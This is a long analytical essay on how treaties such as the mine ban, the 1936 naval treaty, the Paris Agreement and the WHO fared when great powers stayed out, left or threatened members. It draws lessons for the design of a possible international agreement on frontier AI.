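In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, the political scientist Adam Bower treats international law as a social practice and argues that a treaty can create expectations that influence even states that reject it. His later book applies this argument to the mine ban and the International Criminal Court. A review in E-International Relations presents the book as a challenge to scholars who think great powers' interests decide whether global rules succeed. Petrova, who studied how the mine and cluster munition bans began, goes further, arguing that new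 norms can spread *because* great powers oppose them. One reason may be that smaller governments win more praise for leading when great powers refuse to.

Biden's policy fits Bower's account well. In 2022 his administration promised that, except in Korea, it would not help or encourage anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. The United States had refused to join the treaty for 25 years but was using its text as the standard for its own conduct.

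Sceptics reply that great powers follow such rules only while they give up little by doing so. The United States stopped exporting mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty existed, and a country that fights mostly abroad and from the air has little use for minefields. The restraint ended once mines became useful. Russia has laid at least 13 types in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion of 2022. Biden broke his own promise on mines after little more than two years. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called mines a "force multiplier" in a memo ordering a new policy that would lift the geographic limits on their use, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

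It is unclear whether American forces have acted on the new policy. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked whether they had used the Gator system, which scatters anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines together. The photographs showed anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover, as CBS News explained. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the campaign's 2026 report found new use of anti-personnel mines by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. The article does not mention any new use by the United States.

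The sceptics are clearly right about Russia. The American case is more mixed. President Obama adopted limits close to the treaty's in 2014, Trump dropped them in 2020, Biden restored them, and Trump's second administration is dropping them again. The treaty seems to have made restraint the normal policy for some presidents without making it hard for others to reverse. Its influence is also difficult to separate from the weapon's low value to American forces, since either would have led to two decades with almost no use.

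UN votes on the Mine Ban Treaty are a poor guide to how states will act. Support for the General Assembly's yearly resolution on the treaty rose from 142 states in 1997 to 173 in 2024, and more than a dozen countries joined the treaty after repeatedly voting for the resolution. But Myanmar has voted for the resolution since 2022, and its army has laid mines every year since at least 1999.

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than the year before, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Myanmar had the most casualties for the third year in a row. Much of the harm therefore comes from places the treaty does not cover, or from armed groups that no treaty binds.

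### Russia's neighbors leave

On 18 March 2025, the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also planned to leave.

The three Baltic states gave formal notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states had left by the end of 2025 and Poland left on 20 February 2026.

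The military case for leaving the mine ban treaty was weaker than the political one. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces opposed leaving, saying far more efficient and modern weapons could do the same job. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country did not currently need to withdraw to defend itself. Finland's forces wrote in 2022 that they did not see the mines as a critical capability.

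All five had been willing members who attended the treaty's meetings, voted for the UN resolution and condemned Russia's mines. In October 2024 Finland joined the other Nordic countries in reaffirming its commitment to the treaty, but within six months it was preparing to leave.

These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. Lebanon has since joined, and the treaty now has 162 members. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported in November that Poland and Finland plan to make millions of mines, and Lithuania has also said it will produce them. The remaining members did little in response. At their December 2025 meeting they expressed "regret", and New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text was too weak.

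Ukraine's position is different because the treaty does not let a state leave while it is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead, arguing that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances. The other members rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension. ICBL-CMC also argues that the treaty's drafters meant it to apply in wartime, so a war cannot count as an unforeseen change.

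The rule against leaving in wartime protects civilians when the temptation to lay mines is greatest. But it also gives a member that fears war a reason to leave before one starts. Finland's prime minister said that his country faced no immediate military threat and that leaving the treaty would let it prepare more flexibly.

Lithuania had already left a similar agreement. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and then behave much like mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and neither did Estonia, Latvia, Finland or Poland. Lithuania was therefore keeping a limit that neither its closest neighbors nor Russia shared. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and the exit, the first from that convention, took effect on 6 March 2025.

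### Is it really the threat?

Russia's absence alone cannot explain the withdrawals, because all five states joined even though Russia had stayed out from the beginning. The Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland joined in 2012. Russia's conduct changed after they joined. The location of the withdrawing states also suggests that they feared Russia.

| Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty in mid-2025 | Number | Withdrew |
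|---|---|---|
| Border Russia by land and are not allied with it | 7 | 5 |
| Belarus, which borders Russia and is its ally | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 158 | 0 |

The two threatened neighbors that did not withdraw are Ukraine and Norway. Ukraine probably would have withdrawn if the treaty had allowed it. Norway stayed and publicly objected to the withdrawals. Its border with Russia is short and lies in the Arctic, where an invasion may seem less likely. Norway also hosted the conference that adopted the treaty in 1997, so its governments have much more invested in it. Either could be the reason Norway stayed, but its decision shows that a threatening neighbor does not make withdrawal inevitable.

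Members far from Russia have stayed in the treaty despite other threats. Armed groups recently laid mines in ten member states, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria, and none of the ten has left. Minefields are of limited use against insurgents who move among civilians, so these governments had less to gain from regaining the right to use mines.

Thailand is a closer comparison because its opponent was another state. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying new mines that maimed Thai soldiers. Cambodia denied this, and the two countries fought for four days. Thailand used a treaty procedure that lets one member demand an explanation from another, and presented its evidence to 40 diplomats in Geneva. Cambodia replied through the UN Secretary-General in October. Thailand could not have completed a withdrawal during the fighting, but it does not seem to have wanted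 to leave, since it was among the states that criticized the Europeans for leaving.

Finland had no such procedure to use against Russia, because a state outside the treaty owes its members no explanation. This may be the most important difference between a dangerous member and a dangerous outsider. The victim can use the treaty against a member that breaks the rule, but the treaty restrains only the victim when an outsider lawfully does the same thing.

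The Baltic withdrawals are a reason not to rely too much on the race models, which imply that middle powers should stay in an AI agreement. Estonia and Latvia left even though their own commanders had recently seen no need to. A frightened government may see any restriction as a weakness, even one that does it little harm.

### A naval treaty that planned for Japan's refusal

The Mine Ban Treaty gives a member under threat only two lawful choices, full compliance or withdrawal. The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 offered an intermediate option. Japan walked out of the negotiations in January after the other powers refused to let it build a fleet as large as theirs, and Britain, the United States and France signed without it in March. The treaty limited individual ships but, unlike earlier treaties, did not limit the total size of each navy. A battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons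 and carry guns no larger than 14 inches in caliber.

The signatories knew that Japan might build bigger guns, so they added a condition to the gun limit, often called an escalator clause. If any party to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had not agreed to the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937, the maximum would rise to 16 inches. A shell's weight grows roughly with the cube of its caliber, so the higher limit allowed shells about 50% heavier.

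Japan refused a few days before the deadline, so the clause released both the United States and Britain from the 14-inch limit. The limit never legally bound anyone, because the treaty did not enter into force until July 1937. The United States, whose navy had always preferred the larger gun, at once redesigned its new battleships to carry it. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its next five ships and kept them, because changing the design would have delayed the ships when war seemed close.

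A second clause let members exceed the treaty's limits if an outsider did. By early 1938 the members suspected that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. In February they asked Japan to assure them that it was not, and Japan declined. In June the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. The first of Japan's new ships, the *Yamato*, turned out to displace about 64,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns.

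The limits on smaller ships survived both changes, and members still told each other in advance what they would build. War then ended most of what remained, with Britain and France suspending their obligations in September 1939.

No member left the treaty because of Japan. But the treaty did not hold down the size of battleships, one of its main purposes, and had no visible effect on Japan.

### When an escape clause helps

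A simple calculation shows why members stayed. Suppose each member gains 4 units a year from a limit because it avoids an arms race, but loses 10 if it falls behind an outsider that ignores the limit. If the outsider breaks the limit, a clause lets members match it. They then avoid that loss but give up some or all of the gain. The table gives a member's expected payoff under three designs, for different chances that the outsider breaks the limit.

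| Chance that the outsider exceeds the limit | Fixed limit | Clause with a new limit that still saves 1 | Clause with no new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 40% | 0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 80% | −4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 100% | −6 | 1 | 0 |

With a fixed limit, membership stops being worthwhile once the chance that the outsider will exceed the limit passes 40%. With either escape clause, no member does better by leaving. But if the outsider is certain to exceed the limit and the clause sets no new one, members stay in an agreement that no longer restrains them, so a treaty with a generous escape clause can pass the membership test and still fail the others badly.

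A clause that relaxes a limit when an outsider breaks it is most valuable while the outsider is still undecided. Members can then promise restraint without being trapped by it, and the outsider knows that breaking the limit will gain it no lasting advantage. If the outsider has already refused, as Japan practically had in 1936, the stricter rule is little more than an offer. A middle-power treaty that capped training runs, and lifted the cap whenever an American company exceeded it, would have no effect from the first day. But the clause could work in a ban on something no leading state does yet, such as letting AI order the use of nuclear weapons.

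How far the limit loosens also matters. The 1936 treaty moved to a new ceiling and kept its other rules, so members did not have to negotiate from scratch. Finke similarly distinguishes between conditions that relax an AI agreement and conditions that end it. None of the eight agreements or groups of agreements in his survey specifies conditions for ending it entirely.

However, Finke wants the limit on AI training to loosen when the danger has fallen, for instance because safety research has advanced, whereas the naval clause loosened the limit when the danger had risen. Loosening a limit as danger rises is reasonable for warships, since a bigger fleet can protect its owner from another fleet. It makes much less sense for loss of control over AI, where a second reckless project would add to the danger from the first.

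An escape clause would also have damaged the mine ban in a way it did not damage the naval treaty. Members might have stayed if they could have mined their borders whenever a neighbor used mines against them. But the ban's moral force comes from members' promise "never under any circumstances" to use mines, and governments could hardly condemn a weapon as inhumane while reserving the right to use it. The cluster munitions convention makes a narrower exception by letting members take part in joint military operations with states that still use the weapon, which allowed American allies to join without giving up their alliance.

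### A nuclear ban with no nuclear-armed members

Members need an escape clause only if they give something up by joining a treaty. Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons give up very little. The treaty, which entered into force in January 2021, forbids them to make, own, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. More than 70 states are parties, but nearly all of them had promised decades earlier, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, never to acquire the weapons.

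None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear ban treaty, and neither has any NATO member. *Towards a Global Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Miller, 2024) counts states that depend on a nuclear power's protection as the next most important group after the nine. The treaty therefore lacks nearly every government whose policy it would change.

Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons have stayed in it and continued to implement it. They gave any nuclear-armed state that joins ten years to destroy its weapons, and any state hosting another's weapons 90 days to remove them. They also set up a scientific advisory group and began planning help for people harmed by nuclear tests, although by 2025 they were still discussing a fund to pay for it.

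The members have not brought about the destruction of a single warhead. About 12,000 remain in the world, and China is adding to its stock. Because the members account for none of the dangerous activity, even their perfect compliance does not directly reduce the danger. Any effect has to come through outsiders' opinions and conduct.

Supporters of the treaty see a sign of this in the 2022 declaration by G20 leaders, six of them from nuclear-armed states, that the use or threat of nuclear weapons is "inadmissible". The ban treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats five months earlier. But the G20 governments had strong reasons of their own to object, because Russia was making such threats over Ukraine. Whatever its effect on outsiders, the mine ban at least led to the destruction of 55 million mines.

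### How AI compares with mines, battleships and warheads

Mines leave physical evidence. Factory markings show who made them, and a British specialist could tell from photographs that mines on the Thai border had been there for no more than a few months. Frontier AI is harder to verify, as battleships were in the 1930s. Satellites can spot a large data center, much as spies could spot a shipyard, but they cannot show what the chips are computing. In 1938 the naval powers had to act on Japan's refusal to say whether it was building battleships above the treaty limits. Members of an AI treaty might also have to act on an outsider's silence, so an outsider could lead them to loosen their own limits by refusing to answer.

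AI is also far more valuable to armed forces than anti-personnel mines were in 1997. Armies could give up mines because they had other ways to stop an advancing enemy. A government that expects AI to transform cyberwarfare, intelligence and weapons design has no obvious substitute, and its allies will worry about falling behind too. In this respect, general limits on AI development resemble the naval limits, which outsiders ignored and members relaxed. Bans on particular uses could require governments to give up much less military advantage, and may be more like the mine ban.

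Stigma is harder to predict. Campaigners against mines could point to the victims, about 84% of whom were civilians in 2025, and ask for a rule that anyone could understand. People use AI models for homework, medical questions and office work, so a campaign to stigmatize AI as a whole would probably fail. The worst dangers of AI also have no victims yet for campaigners to point to. A narrower target, such as releasing a model that can help design a biological weapon, would be easier to condemn.

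Such condemnation may affect companies sooner than governments. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them, citing falling orders and the political climate, although the United States had never joined the convention. A leading AI developer depends much less on government orders than Textron did. But it needs customers in many countries and researchers who can easily find work elsewhere, and either group could object to a practice that the developer's home government still allows.

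## Whether other members follow when a leading state leaves

The states that left the mine ban feared a country that had never belonged to it. A member's departure may affect the others differently, because they had counted on it to take part. Most of the recent evidence concerns the United States, which signed or joined the main agreements on climate and health and then abandoned them.

### Leave, do less or do more

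When a leading state leaves an agreement, some other members may leave too. Its departure reduces what the agreement can achieve, so members that barely benefited may no longer find it worthwhile to stay. A government that already wanted to leave also risks less criticism if a bigger state has left first.

Other members may stay but do less. They may think it unfair to carry a burden that the departing state has dropped, or worry about their own companies that compete with that state's. The coalition model predicts some of this decline even without resentment or competition, since each member cuts a little less when it has one fewer partner's interests to consider.

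Members may also do more after a leading state leaves. If each extra unit of harm is worse than the last, a departure that adds to the harm makes every remaining cut more valuable. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *After Exit*, suggests that other powerful members may also have political motives, because once the United States has left, they can shape the rules and win prestige by rescuing the institution. The departing state may also have been the main obstacle to a deeper agreement.

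### People who contribute if others do

Economists call people conditional cooperators if they contribute more when others do. *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, a 2001 paper by Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr, describes an experiment with 44 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 tokens on each token contributed, while the group gained 0.6.

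The students wrote down how many tokens they would give at each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group, from 0 to 20. In each group, one randomly chosen member's answers determined that member's actual contribution, so anyone who exaggerated their generosity risked having to give that much.

Half of the students gave more when the others gave more, though usually a little less than the others' average. About 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14% matched the others' average until it reached about half of the tokens, then gave less as the others gave more.

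Fischbacher and Gächter repeated the exercise with 140 people in a 2010 article and found similar shares of conditional cooperators (55%) and free riders (23%). When participants played ten rounds with changing partners, contributions fell steadily. Most conditional cooperators contributed less than they expected others to, so each disappointing round lowered both their expectations and their next contribution. Cooperation can therefore decline even if nobody becomes more selfish.

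To see how this could affect a treaty, suppose each country would cut its emissions by 2 points regardless of what others do, plus *r* times the world's average cut. If every country takes part, each cuts 2 / (1 − *r*). If a country with 15% of emissions then stops cutting, each of the others cuts 2 / (1 − 0.85*r*).

| Responsiveness to others (*r*) | Each country's cut before the departure | Each remaining country's cut afterwards | Change |
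|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | −13% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 8.5 | −57% |

Responsive members achieve far more together, but they also react much more strongly when one of them leaves.

Voters may be less responsive than students in a laboratory. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz used surveys from the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for limiting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. People were more willing to punish polluters in other ways, such as economic sanctions or public criticism. A government that weakened its own targets because Washington had done so might therefore not please its voters.

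### What the data on withdrawals show

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, report 488 exits since 1914 in a dataset of 534 organizations. They compiled the cases mainly from news reports. About 80% of the exits were voluntary withdrawals, and the rest were suspensions.

One state's exit does not usually prompt others, but an exit by an economically or politically powerful state makes further exits more likely. This finding comes from statistical tests covering about 200 withdrawals from 493 organizations since 1945. The main factors linked to withdrawal were an earlier exit by a powerful member and a growing gap between a state's preferences and those of other members.

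Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's clearest example is the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). Britain left in 2012, and eight countries, including France, Belgium and Denmark, followed by 2017. The researchers caution that states leaving at about the same time may share a grievance rather than be following one another. UNIDO's earlier history supports this caution. When the United States left in 1996, UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget, but Britain and Germany stayed because the organization reformed. If only the departing state's size mattered, they should have been more likely to leave then.

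Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* They counted an organization as dead if it had fewer than three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat. They estimated how a withdrawal in one year changed the organization's risk of death in the next.

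Withdrawals in general had no clear effect on whether an organization failed. The exit of a founding member raised the risk of failure about fivefold, although in some cases the organization was already failing and the exit was only a symptom.

By contrast, the estimated risk that an organization would die after an economically powerful state left was almost zero, probably only because none of the organizations in the sample died within a year of such an exit. Over longer periods, five of the 51 organizations that lost a powerful member did die. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, argued that the risk rises when a larger share of members leaves, but the published article found no clear effect.

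An organization can survive for decades while achieving little, so Heinkelmann-Wild set a stricter test. He collected 115 cases between 1945 and 2020 in which the United States left an institution, stopped all funding for one, or refused to ratify an agreement it had signed. An institution passed only if participation, commitment and activity all held up over the next ten years. About 65% passed. The pass rate was 80% for organizations and 55% for agreements, which often have no staff or budget of their own.

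Institutions did better if they had more powerful members besides the United States. If the United States was especially important to the problem, their chance of passing fell by about 29 percentage points. Heinkelmann-Wild judged that importance partly from press and expert reports on whether cooperation without the United States was still worthwhile, so the measure may partly reflect how the institution turned out. The result is still a bad sign for agreements on frontier AI, because the United States matters more to frontier AI than to almost any other problem.

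### Kyoto: a delayed loss of members

The Kyoto Protocol entered into force in 2005 without the United States, and its members did not quickly leave. Canada had ratified it in December 2002, more than a year after President Bush rejected the treaty. Difficulties arose when members had to decide whether to accept new targets for the years after 2012.

In December 2010 Japan said that it would not take a second target under the Kyoto Protocol under any circumstances. It argued that the countries with targets produced only 27% of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide, because the United States had stayed out and China had no target. Russia also refused a second target. Canada announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw from the protocol, and it left a year later.

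The second period, from 2013 to 2020, covered only about 15% of world emissions. Canada, Japan and Russia together produced roughly 11%, so their decisions explain most of the drop. The amendment setting the new targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

American absence clearly influenced Canada, which sells most of its exports to the United States. In 2010 Canada set a new goal outside the protocol, copying the American target of cutting emissions to 17% below their 2005 level. It also made its cooperation conditional by saying it would adjust its goal to match whatever Congress enacted.

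But Canada also had other reasons to leave. The Conservatives, who had long opposed Kyoto, won power in 2006 and a majority in 2011. Canada's emissions in 2009 were about 17% above their 1990 level, while its target was 6% below that level. The environment minister put the cost of meeting the target at 14 billion Canadian dollars, and by leaving before the end of 2012, Canada avoided any penalty for missing it. Canada might well have stayed if it had met its target.

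Japan's refusal to take a second target is more directly linked to the missing powers, because it came before the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 made Japan's emissions harder to cut. But Japan objected that neither the United States nor China had binding targets, so its refusal cannot be attributed to the United States alone. Australia, by contrast, ratified in December 2007 after a change of government and later took a second target, although the United States was still outside.

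### Paris: no imitators, but uneven effort

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Members could not give notice in the treaty's first three years, and a withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, so the United States did not formally leave until 4 November 2020. It rejoined under President Biden the following February, having been formally absent for 107 days. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect a year later. In January 2026 he also ordered the country to withdraw from the 1992 climate convention that underlies the Paris Agreement.

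No other party left the Paris Agreement after the first US exit, and none had followed by the time the second took effect. IIED's *US Paris withdrawal* reported that the 2017 US announcement led governments on every continent to reaffirm their commitment. Jair Bolsonaro threatened during his 2018 campaign to withdraw Brazil but dropped the idea.

The Paris Agreement's design gave other members little reason to leave. Each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf (2018), in *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement*, argue that domestic politics drives these targets, so American absence need not undermine them. Climate Strategies' *Assessing the US retreat from the Paris Agreement* adds that the long wait before the first US exit took effect weakened its immediate signal. Bush's refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast,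 took effect at once.

#### Targets and money

Members' pledges are a better test of whether they followed the United States than whether they stayed in the Paris Agreement. In the autumn of 2020, before Americans voted, China, Japan and South Korea each set a date for reaching net-zero emissions or carbon neutrality. In December the European Union raised its 2030 target from a 40% cut to 55%. All four acted before the United States rejoined. Brazil, however, changed its baseline, which allowed it to emit more.

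Some members did respond to the American return. Japan and Canada announced much stronger 2030 targets at a summit Biden hosted in April 2021. They might have done so anyway, since all members had to update their targets around then, but the timing suggests American participation made a difference.

The next round of targets, for 2035, was due in February 2025, just after Trump gave notice of withdrawal for the second time. More than 90% of parties missed the deadline, but over a hundred had submitted by the end of the November climate conference in Brazil, which the American government did not attend. China promised to cut emissions 7–10% below their peak, its first target for an absolute cut, though a modest one. Governments had missed earlier deadlines too, so the delay is weak evidence that the American departure reduced their effort.

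Money was harder to replace, but other members clearly filled a gap in the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries. The United States had pledged $3 billion of the fund's first $10.3 billion but had paid only $1 billion when Trump stopped contributing. In 2019 other countries pledged almost $10 billion for the next period, and Britain, France and Germany doubled their contributions.

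It has been harder to repeat since 2025. The Trump administration canceled about $4 billion in unpaid pledges to the fund, while Britain, France and Germany were cutting their aid budgets to pay for defense or reduce deficits. The American departure did not directly cause those cuts, but American pressure on Europe to spend more on defense probably contributed.

#### What a simulation predicted

*How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, 2020) simulates a temporary US absence from the agreement. The model has 162 actors, counting the EU as one. Each actor starts from its existing pledge and adds to it in response to what others have promised and done. Actors give more weight to others' promises once reviews have shown that those others keep them.

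The researchers compared a United States that stayed with one that delayed its cuts by four years (one Trump term) or ten years (two terms in a row). They ran the model with about a million combinations of assumptions. If members never weakened their targets, the share of runs that kept emissions within a generous budget for 2°C of warming was 0.64% when the United States stayed, 0.33% after one term and 0.12% after two. The researchers do not treat these shares as probabilities.

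The American departure affected little besides American emissions if countries ignored one another, but it also raised emissions elsewhere if countries were highly responsive to each other. In one optimistic scenario, the effect on other countries' emissions exceeded the effect on American emissions after about 20 years. To make up for each Trump term, other countries would have needed to cut emissions by at least one extra percentage point in every five-year period.

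But the researchers assumed that countries never respond to a departure by doing more. They could therefore use the model to estimate the damage from lost effort, but not to test whether members would fill the gap, as they did with the Green Climate Fund in 2019. Events also differed from both scenarios. The United States returned after one term with a stronger target, and then left again.

Cheap technology probably explains much of why the agreement has held up. The cost of electricity from large new solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, and China came to dominate the manufacture of panels and batteries. The Chinese government wanted to sell them, so it had good reason to support the treaty whether or not the United States belonged. Van Coppenolle suggests that the second exit could make the agreement more robust, but separating that effect from the effects of prices and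 elections will take years.

### The World Health Organization: a follower and a funding gap

In 2020, Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization (WHO), but Biden canceled the withdrawal before it took effect. Trump tried again on his first day back in office in January 2025. *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump's Decision* (Ahmad, 2025) reported that the exit was due in January 2026, after the required year's notice.

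Argentina announced its own exit on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after Trump's order. This is the closest thing to direct imitation in the three cases. But President Javier Milei had already criticized the WHO's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic and wanted a close alliance with Trump, so the American exit may have been more an opportunity than a reason for him to leave. *Ninguna otra medida* (Czubaj, 2026) reports that the WHO's assembly simply took note of Argentina's decision, in the hope that it would return.

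Milei also disliked the Paris Agreement and had recalled his negotiators from a climate conference in November 2024, but Argentina was still a party when the second American exit took effect. Trade is one likely reason, because the agreement between the EU and Mercosur, the South American bloc to which Argentina belongs, makes remaining in the Paris Agreement an essential condition. No comparable trade deal depended on WHO membership. A sympathetic government may therefore follow a leading state out of an agreement only when it would lose little by leaving.

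The United States had provided about 15% of the WHO's budget. In May 2025 the remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20%, and China promised $500 million over five years. These commitments did not close the gap. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and dismissed many staff.

#### A pandemic agreement without the United States

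The WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in the same month, after the United States had left the talks in January. In committee, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against it and 11 abstained. The agreement commits members to better prevention and surveillance. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests, with at least half of that donated.

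Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the absence of the United States may have made the WHO Pandemic Agreement possible, because its preferences differed from those of the other members. The timing fits, since negotiators missed their deadline in 2024, when the United States was still taking part, and succeeded three months after it left. But they had settled much of the text before it left, under an American government that supported the talks. They also postponed the hardest part, the detailed rules for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the products made from them. Countries cannot ratify the agreement until members adopt those rules in an annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

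The main dispute over sharing, between richer countries with drug companies and poorer countries that wanted reliable access to vaccines, continued after the United States left. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a separate declaration on pandemics, and Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026) described continuing disputes over access to vaccines. The vote was 153 to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. La Nación's *La Argentina rechazó una declaración de la ONU* (2026) noted that only New Zealand and Paraguay abstained and that the declaration is not binding. Very few governments sided with Washington, but the declaration also required little of those that supported it.

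### An AI agreement that a leading state joins and then leaves

These cases suggest that middle powers would mostly stay in an AI agreement if the United States left, especially if the agreement let them set their own commitments. But unlike cheaper solar panels, which helped members keep their climate promises, cheaper chips and better algorithms make it easier to break a limit on AI development. Members would therefore face growing temptation to break it just as their largest partner left. Harstad also points out that Kyoto and Paris are two data points, too few for firm conclusions even about climate.

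If both leading states had joined and the United States then left, China's response would matter most. China stayed in the Paris Agreement after the American withdrawal, but it could sell solar panels without worrying that American emissions would give the United States a military advantage. By the logic of the race model, China would be much more likely than a middle power to abandon its limits on frontier AI development.

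A state that joins and later leaves can do damage that a permanent outsider cannot. Suppose ten middle powers each pay $6 million a year toward a shared laboratory for testing AI models, and the United States pays $40 million. If the United States leaves, the others must raise their contributions by two thirds or lose 40% of the laboratory's budget. If it had never joined, they would have planned for a $60 million laboratory. The remaining members might also lose access to American models for testing, which money could not easily replace. A departing state would also leave with knowledge of how inspectors detect violations.

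A leading state's departure may also leave the remaining members with weak rules. Negotiators often soften a text to win over such a state, as they did in the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the softer terms remain if it leaves. A state that makes clear from the start that it will stay out has less chance to get such concessions.

Temporary membership still has advantages. While a leading state belongs, inspectors can examine its most capable models, and a limit on training can give safety researchers more time. Leaving also has consequences that a state that never joined doesn't face. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025) that investors and other governments trust a state less after it breaks a commitment of this kind. About half of the states that withdraw from international organizations eventually return, so the remaining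 members have good reason to make returning easy.

Waiting for a state to rejoin is riskier with an AI agreement than with a climate agreement. The Paris Agreement could withstand a four-year gap in American policy because warming depends on emissions over many decades. Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI less than four years ago. If the United States left an AI agreement for one presidential term, its companies might build the systems the agreement was meant to prevent before the next president could rejoin.

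The long delay that softened the first American exit from Paris would also be hard to copy. The four-month notice period that Finke recommends for AI would leave the other members little time to replace American money, computing power and staff. They could prepare by limiting any one state's share of the budget and keeping test methods and data in several countries, but the American models would still be under American control.

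## When an outsider works against the agreement

The United States has threatened members of some international agreements, though it did not punish the countries that stayed in the Paris Agreement when it left. In the coalition and race models, an outsider affects members only through its own pollution or progress, so those models cannot predict how members will respond to direct threats.

### Why threats can be cheaper than offers

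An outsider has to pay each member it buys off, but it spends nothing on a threat that works, because it never has to carry it out. Suppose an agreement has 60 members, membership is worth 3 to each, and the outsider can punish at most ten countries, each of which would lose 12. If nobody knows which ten it will choose, each member expects to lose 2 (12 × 10/60) by staying, which is less than membership is worth, so it stays.

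The outsider does better by naming its ten targets in advance. Each target would lose 12 by staying in the agreement to keep a benefit worth 3, so all ten leave. The outsider can then name ten more and repeat this until no members remain, without punishing anyone.

Members can prevent this by sharing the damage. The total penalty is 120, or 2 for each of the 60 members, so everyone still gains 1 by staying. The 50 unpunished members pay 2 each, enough to give every punished member 10. This works as long as more than 40 members take part and money can compensate for the loss, which it can't if the outsider withdraws a military guarantee.

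### The shipping framework

Ships produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework. Ships whose fuel exceeded emission limits would pay a charge into a fund for cleaner shipping and help for developing countries. The American delegation had walked out of the talks and warned of reciprocal measures, but 63 states, including China, voted for the draft and 16 voted against.

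The framework therefore advanced despite American absence and a vague warning. The United States spent the six months before formal adoption was due in October organizing against it. A week before the October meeting, three cabinet secretaries threatened countries that voted in favor with visa restrictions, port bans for their ships, commercial penalties and sanctions on officials, according to AFP's *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax* (2025).

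Nine diplomats involved in the talks told Friedman, Bearak and Smialek (*Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*) about more specific threats made in private, mostly against small or poor countries that depend on the United States. American officials reportedly warned the Philippines that its sailors could not disembark at American ports, and told a Jamaican negotiator that he would never be able to visit the United States again. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said he had personally spoken with officials in about 20 countries. The administration denied intimidating anyone but acknowledged that it had derailed the deal.

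On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*. Adjournment needed only a simple majority, while adoption needed two thirds of the votes. But the framework's supporters probably lacked the votes to adopt it anyway, since the 49 states that opposed the delay were 46% of those voting for or against it.

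Countries that register many foreign-owned ships were especially exposed to the threat of port bans. Panama voted for the framework in April but for delay in October. Liberia, which has 16% of the world's tonnage by the Journal of Commerce's figures, went from abstaining to supporting delay. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained in October although the EU had agreed to oppose the delay (Politis' *EU Rift at IMO as Cyprus and Greece Abstain*).

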